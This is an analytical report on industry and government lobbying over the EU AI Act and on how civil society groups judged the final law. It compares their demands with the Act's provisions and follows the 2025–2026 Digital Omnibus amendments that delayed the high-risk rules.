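- The records are incomplete. Transparency International EU's *Green Deal imbalance unveiled* notes that only Commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general have to publish meetings, and that before November 2023 the duty covered only MEPs with specific legislative roles.
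- Having most of the meetings did not get industry everything it wanted. The Parliament, where it had two-thirds of them, still voted for duties on foundation models.

Industry was also divided. In October, Microsoft argued for rules that covered only the most capable models, while Google wanted the negotiators to reject the top tier.

Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained show that on 13 October, four days before the press reported the tiered plan, Microsoft sent governments a position paper adapted to it. Microsoft therefore probably had inside information. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with replacement wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles. Three of its four columns reproduced the institutions' own texts and only the last contained Meta's suggestions, but few civil society groups could have produced such a document.

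The three governments repeated an argument that Microsoft had made to the Commission in March, that the law should regulate applications and not technology. They may not have taken it from Microsoft, since the Commission had based its 2021 proposal on the same principle, before foundation models became an issue.

For France, a domestic explanation fits the timing better. France had proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, when it held the Council presidency, although a presidency's drafts do not always reflect the country's own position. Mistral launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million four weeks later. One of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister whom President Macron listened to, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. O helped initiate the June letter, and wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Over the summer,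 Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put O in charge of EU relations. By November, France was leading the opposition.

There is less evidence on Germany. The country had placed its hopes in Aleph Alpha, a start-up that had recently raised $500 million, and AlgorithmWatch named it and Mistral among the companies complaining of overregulation. The economics minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. *Byte by byte* documents Aleph Alpha's funding and political support but no specific lobbying by the company, and it names no comparable company for Italy.

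The American developers stood to gain whichever explanation is right, because the three governments wanted to abolish the top tier, which would have applied mainly to those developers.

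## How did they judge the final Act, and does its text bear them out?

The civil society groups that had campaigned on the AI Act mostly called the final law a disappointment with some real gains, and its text largely supports them. They overstated a few losses, though, and their most detailed verdict missed that most private companies do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The main verdicts came from the EDRi-led coalition, AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory. People vs Big Tech appears to have published none at the time, but it began defending the Act in its own name in late 2025, when the Commission was about to reopen it.

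### The first verdicts

The day after the deal, EDRi wrote in *EU AI Act* (2023) that it was "too soon to celebrate". Negotiators had won some protections, but in EDRi's view the law as a whole did not put people's rights first.

AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal* was more positive about the details, noting that the list of bans had grown considerably since the Commission's proposal and that people would be able to complain and ask for explanations. Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's executive director, was glad that developers of large general-purpose models would not simply regulate themselves, but called their duties "rather minimal". The organisation had also wanted protection for click workers, who do low-paid online tasks such as labelling training data.

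Both judged a political agreement before its final wording existed. The coalition gave its fuller verdict on 3 April 2024 in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis of the 6 March text. Of the nine organisations whose staff contributed, Amnesty International appears to be the only network member. It had already published its own verdict in March, under the headline that the rulebook "fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies".

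### What became of each demand

The table compares the main demands of 2023 with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Demand | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban facial recognition in public, live and recorded, for everyone | Bans only live use for policing, with exceptions (Article 5) | Partly met |
| Ban predictive policing | Bans predicting a person's crimes "solely" from a profile or personality traits (Article 5) | Partly met |
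| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5) | Partly met |
| Ban sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Bans it for race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life and sexual orientation (Article 5) | Partly met |
| Ban profiling and forecasting in migration | Makes individual risk assessments high-risk and leaves forecasting off the list (Annex III) | Refused |
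| No blanket exemption for national security | Exempts systems used exclusively for it (Article 2(3)) | Refused |
| No opt-out from the high-risk list | Lets providers opt out under certain conditions (Article 6(3)) | Refused |
| A FRIA by every deployer of a high-risk system | Covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers (Article 27) | Partly met |
| A public register of every high-risk use, police included | Covers public bodies only, with a secret section for police and migration authorities (Article 49) | Partly met |
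| Notice and information for affected people | Gives notice, and an explanation of important decisions, for most listed systems (Articles 26 and 86) | Partly met |
| Complaints, including by public interest groups | Lets any person or organisation complain to a national authority (Article 85) | Met |
| Binding duties for general-purpose models | Requires documentation from most developers and risk reduction from the largest (Articles 53 and 55) | Met |

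The last row is marked "met" because the letter Avaaz published in November 2023 opposed voluntary codes without specifying which duties should replace them. AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted much more.

### Police, borders and national security

The exceptions for live facial recognition resemble those the Commission proposed in 2021, and police still normally need permission before using it. They may now search for suspects in 16 types of serious crime, down from 32, and each must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system.

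The April paper warned that the Act "paves the way to legalise" some uses of live facial recognition. That is fair, but it omits an important condition. Under Article 5(5), police can use the exceptions only if their country passes a law allowing it. Without such a law, the full ban on police use remains, so campaigners who failed to secure that ban in Brussels can still win it in national parliaments.

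Their criticism of the rules on recorded footage went too far. They argued that the Act might let police search recordings on suspicion of any crime, a lower threshold than under data protection law. Article 26(10) does not require the crime to be serious, but it expressly leaves the stricter data protection rules in force. It also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. If someone breaks a window at a demonstration that police have filmed, police could search the footage for that person but could not identify everyone else just for attending.

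The authors also wrongly wrote that the ban on biometric categorisation covers only workplaces and education, a limit that applies instead to the ban on emotion recognition. The categorisation ban applies everywhere, with a vaguely worded exception for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Act's preamble gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which suggests that the exception should be read narrowly.

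They could have criticized the Act's ban on predictive policing more harshly. The word "solely" lets a police force argue that its system is legal because it also uses facts about a crime, and the ban does not cover predictions about places. A system with fixed rules, like the Dutch ProKid, might fall outside the Act entirely, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The April analysis does not discuss this definition of AI, although Access Now had warned about a narrow definition in 2021.

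The criticism of the national security exemption was mostly right. The exemption applies only to systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, so a police force that uses the same cameras to catch thieves has to follow the Act. But the Act has no procedure for checking whether a government claims the exemption honestly. Calling the result "a largely digital rights-free zone" was still an exaggeration, since national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights continue to apply.

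Migrants gained the least. Border authorities can still use AI "lie detectors" and emotion recognition on asylum seekers, subject to the high-risk rules. AI in the EU's large migration databases, such as the fingerprint database Eurodac, does not have to comply until the end of 2030.

### Assessments, registers and complaints

The coalition took credit for persuading the EU to include the FRIA, but objected that deployers must describe the risks of harm without any explicit duty to decide whether those risks are acceptable, and that they do not have to consult the people affected. The European Commission's *Article 27* confirms this. A deployer has to set out, among other things, who could be harmed and how, and what it will do "in the case of the materialisation of those risks". It can also reuse an earlier assessment for similar cases, although the coalition had wanted a new one before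 each deployment.

The April paper overlooks the largest gap, which is that only some users of high-risk AI have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A city that uses AI to assess benefit claims must do one, and so must a bank that uses it to score borrowers. A supermarket chain that uses AI to reject job applicants does not have to, even though hiring is on the high-risk list. Avaaz and its co-signatories had asked for assessments of all high-risk uses, "public and private", so this was a bigger defeat than the coalition's verdict suggests.

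The authors did notice that private deployers are also exempt from registration. They were right about the police too. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a section only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, so a journalist cannot find out from the register that a system exists.

They described the opt-out in Article 6(3) as a "self-regulatory exercise". A provider can use it if the system poses no significant risk and, for example, only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile people never qualify. National authorities can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules, so the opt-out is more than self-regulation. But the provider decides first, and an authority with few staff may never check the decision. For police and migration systems, the provider does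 not have to register its reasons.

The authors were wrong to say that public interest organisations could not complain to national authorities. Article 85 gives that right to "any natural or legal person", which includes organisations, and they do not need a victim to come forward first. The authors' doubts about what a complaint would achieve were better founded. The Act only requires the authority to take a complaint into account in its supervision, and does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation.

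### Did Big Tech win on general-purpose AI?

Shortly before Parliament's vote, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a network member, argued in its article "Trojan horses" that the start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had served Big Tech's interests. It said the negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding duties for general-purpose AI and left "only a set of transparency rules", with stricter duties for models above a computing threshold that only GPT-4 met.

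The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs in training. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters, it would need 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold.

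Developers above the threshold must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers below it mainly have to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter group if it is just as capable.

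Corporate Europe Observatory was therefore right about smaller models, whose developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks under the Parliament's text. It was too pessimistic about the large ones. GPT-4 was probably not the only model above the threshold even in March 2024, because Google had already released Gemini Ultra. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, more models will cross it as developers use more computing power. The stricter tier, which France, Germany and Italy had wanted to abolish, covers the companies that the network campaigns against. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

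The three governments' plan would have made developers publish a model card. The Act is weaker in this respect, because most of the documentation it requires goes only to regulators and business customers. The maker of the hospital chatbot can now demand information about the underlying language model, but this may not help prevent dangerous medical advice. A smaller developer has no general duty to test its model for such advice, and a larger one must look for harms on a much bigger scale than one bad answer.

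The article was stronger on how the start-ups got their access. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023, and its founder met the whole cabinet at a retreat that August. Lobbying papers obtained by the watchdog LobbyControl show that the company asked for rules on applications rather than models, which became the German position. This is much better evidence of influence on Germany than Corporate Europe Observatory had in 2023.

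The case that the start-ups were acting for Big Tech is weaker. Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral in February 2024 and a €15 million investment, but the article only raises the question of whether the two were already negotiating while Mistral was lobbying. Mistral also had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

### The network's own paper on AI

People vs Big Tech did not set out its views on AI until September 2024, a month after the Act came into force, when it released the white paper *Beyond Big Tech* with the Balanced Economy Project and IT for Change. Westby and colleagues (2024) argue that a few companies dominate AI because they control the data, computing power and money that large models need. They want regulators to scrutinise deals like Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and governments to support smaller systems built in the public interest. They are wary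 of simple alternatives, because public computing centres could just copy Big Tech's preference for ever larger models, and Mistral, which France had promoted as an open-source champion, later took money from Microsoft.

The paper does not appear to mention the AI Act. It is mostly about who owns the technology, whereas the EDRi-led coalition worried mostly about how police, employers and welfare offices use it. Breaking up Google would not stop a police force from buying facial recognition from another company.

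The Internet Governance Project published a mocking rewrite of the accompanying manifesto, which more than 70 organisations had signed. One joke was that the signatories wanted a "whole of government" effort but would rather not discuss the military and intelligence agencies. The joke points to a real omission, because much of the coalition's criticism of the Act concerned state surveillance. It is unfair to the white paper, though, which calls state surveillance a core risk of public digital infrastructure and asks for safeguards against it.

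### The code of practice and the argument over delay

The Act left many details of the general-purpose AI rules to a code of practice. Following the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, so a company that refuses to sign has to show in some other way that it meets them. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while civil society groups had to compete for attention among hundreds of participants. Some special access was reasonable, since the developers know how their models work and would have to apply the code, but they had the most to gain from weakening it. The Commission published the code that July, and Meta refused to sign.

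The same month, the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Civil society groups and academics wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. The Commission largely sided with the companies. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

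The best reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Standards are meant to make such requirements testable, and a company that follows the official ones can presume it complies. Without them, a small firm selling hiring software would have had to guess what was required, and might have had to pay for the work twice. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) names late standards and compliance costs as the concerns behind the proposal.

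This is a good argument for postponing providers' technical duties. It is a much weaker argument for postponing FRIAs, which are also high-risk duties under Article 27, because a city can write down whom its benefits software could harm without an accuracy standard.

The delay also gives companies more time to release systems that the high-risk rules won't immediately cover, because most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sells hiring software to private employers therefore has a reason to release it just before the deadline. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns of such a rush to market.

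### The campaign against the Omnibus

Shortly before the Commission published its Digital Omnibus proposal, People vs Big Tech signed a statement on the AI Act, this time under its own name. In *“Stop the Digital Omnibus,” Say 127 Civil Society Organisations* (2025), the network, EDRi and 125 other organisations asked the Commission to stop all attempts to reopen the Act and other digital laws. They relied on leaked drafts, and warned that providers could "unilaterally and secretly" exempt themselves from the high-risk rules if they no longer had to register their use of the Article 6(3) opt-out. The danger was real, but they overstated it a little, because providers would still have had to document their reasons and show them to an authority that asked.

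The network also promoted WeMove Europe's *Keep Big Tech Accountable!* (2026), a petition to keep the Act's original timetable, including for high-risk systems. When EU leaders met in Brussels, probably in June 2026, People vs Big Tech joined a protest and argued that Europe would not reduce its dependence on American technology companies by weakening the rules they must follow. It pointed out that Europeans had just lost access to a major US AI model overnight. That shows how dependent Europe is, but supporters of the Omnibus could use the same event to argue for easing the burden on European developers.

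Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) urged both institutions to reject them, although the negotiators had kept the registration duty for providers who opt out. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a network member, called keeping this duty "the only good news" (Liberties, 2026). Providers must now register less information, and AI built into machinery moves largely to separate rules on machine safety. EDRi also objected that companies would now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

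The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original bans have applied since February 2025. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), no authority had announced any action to enforce them.
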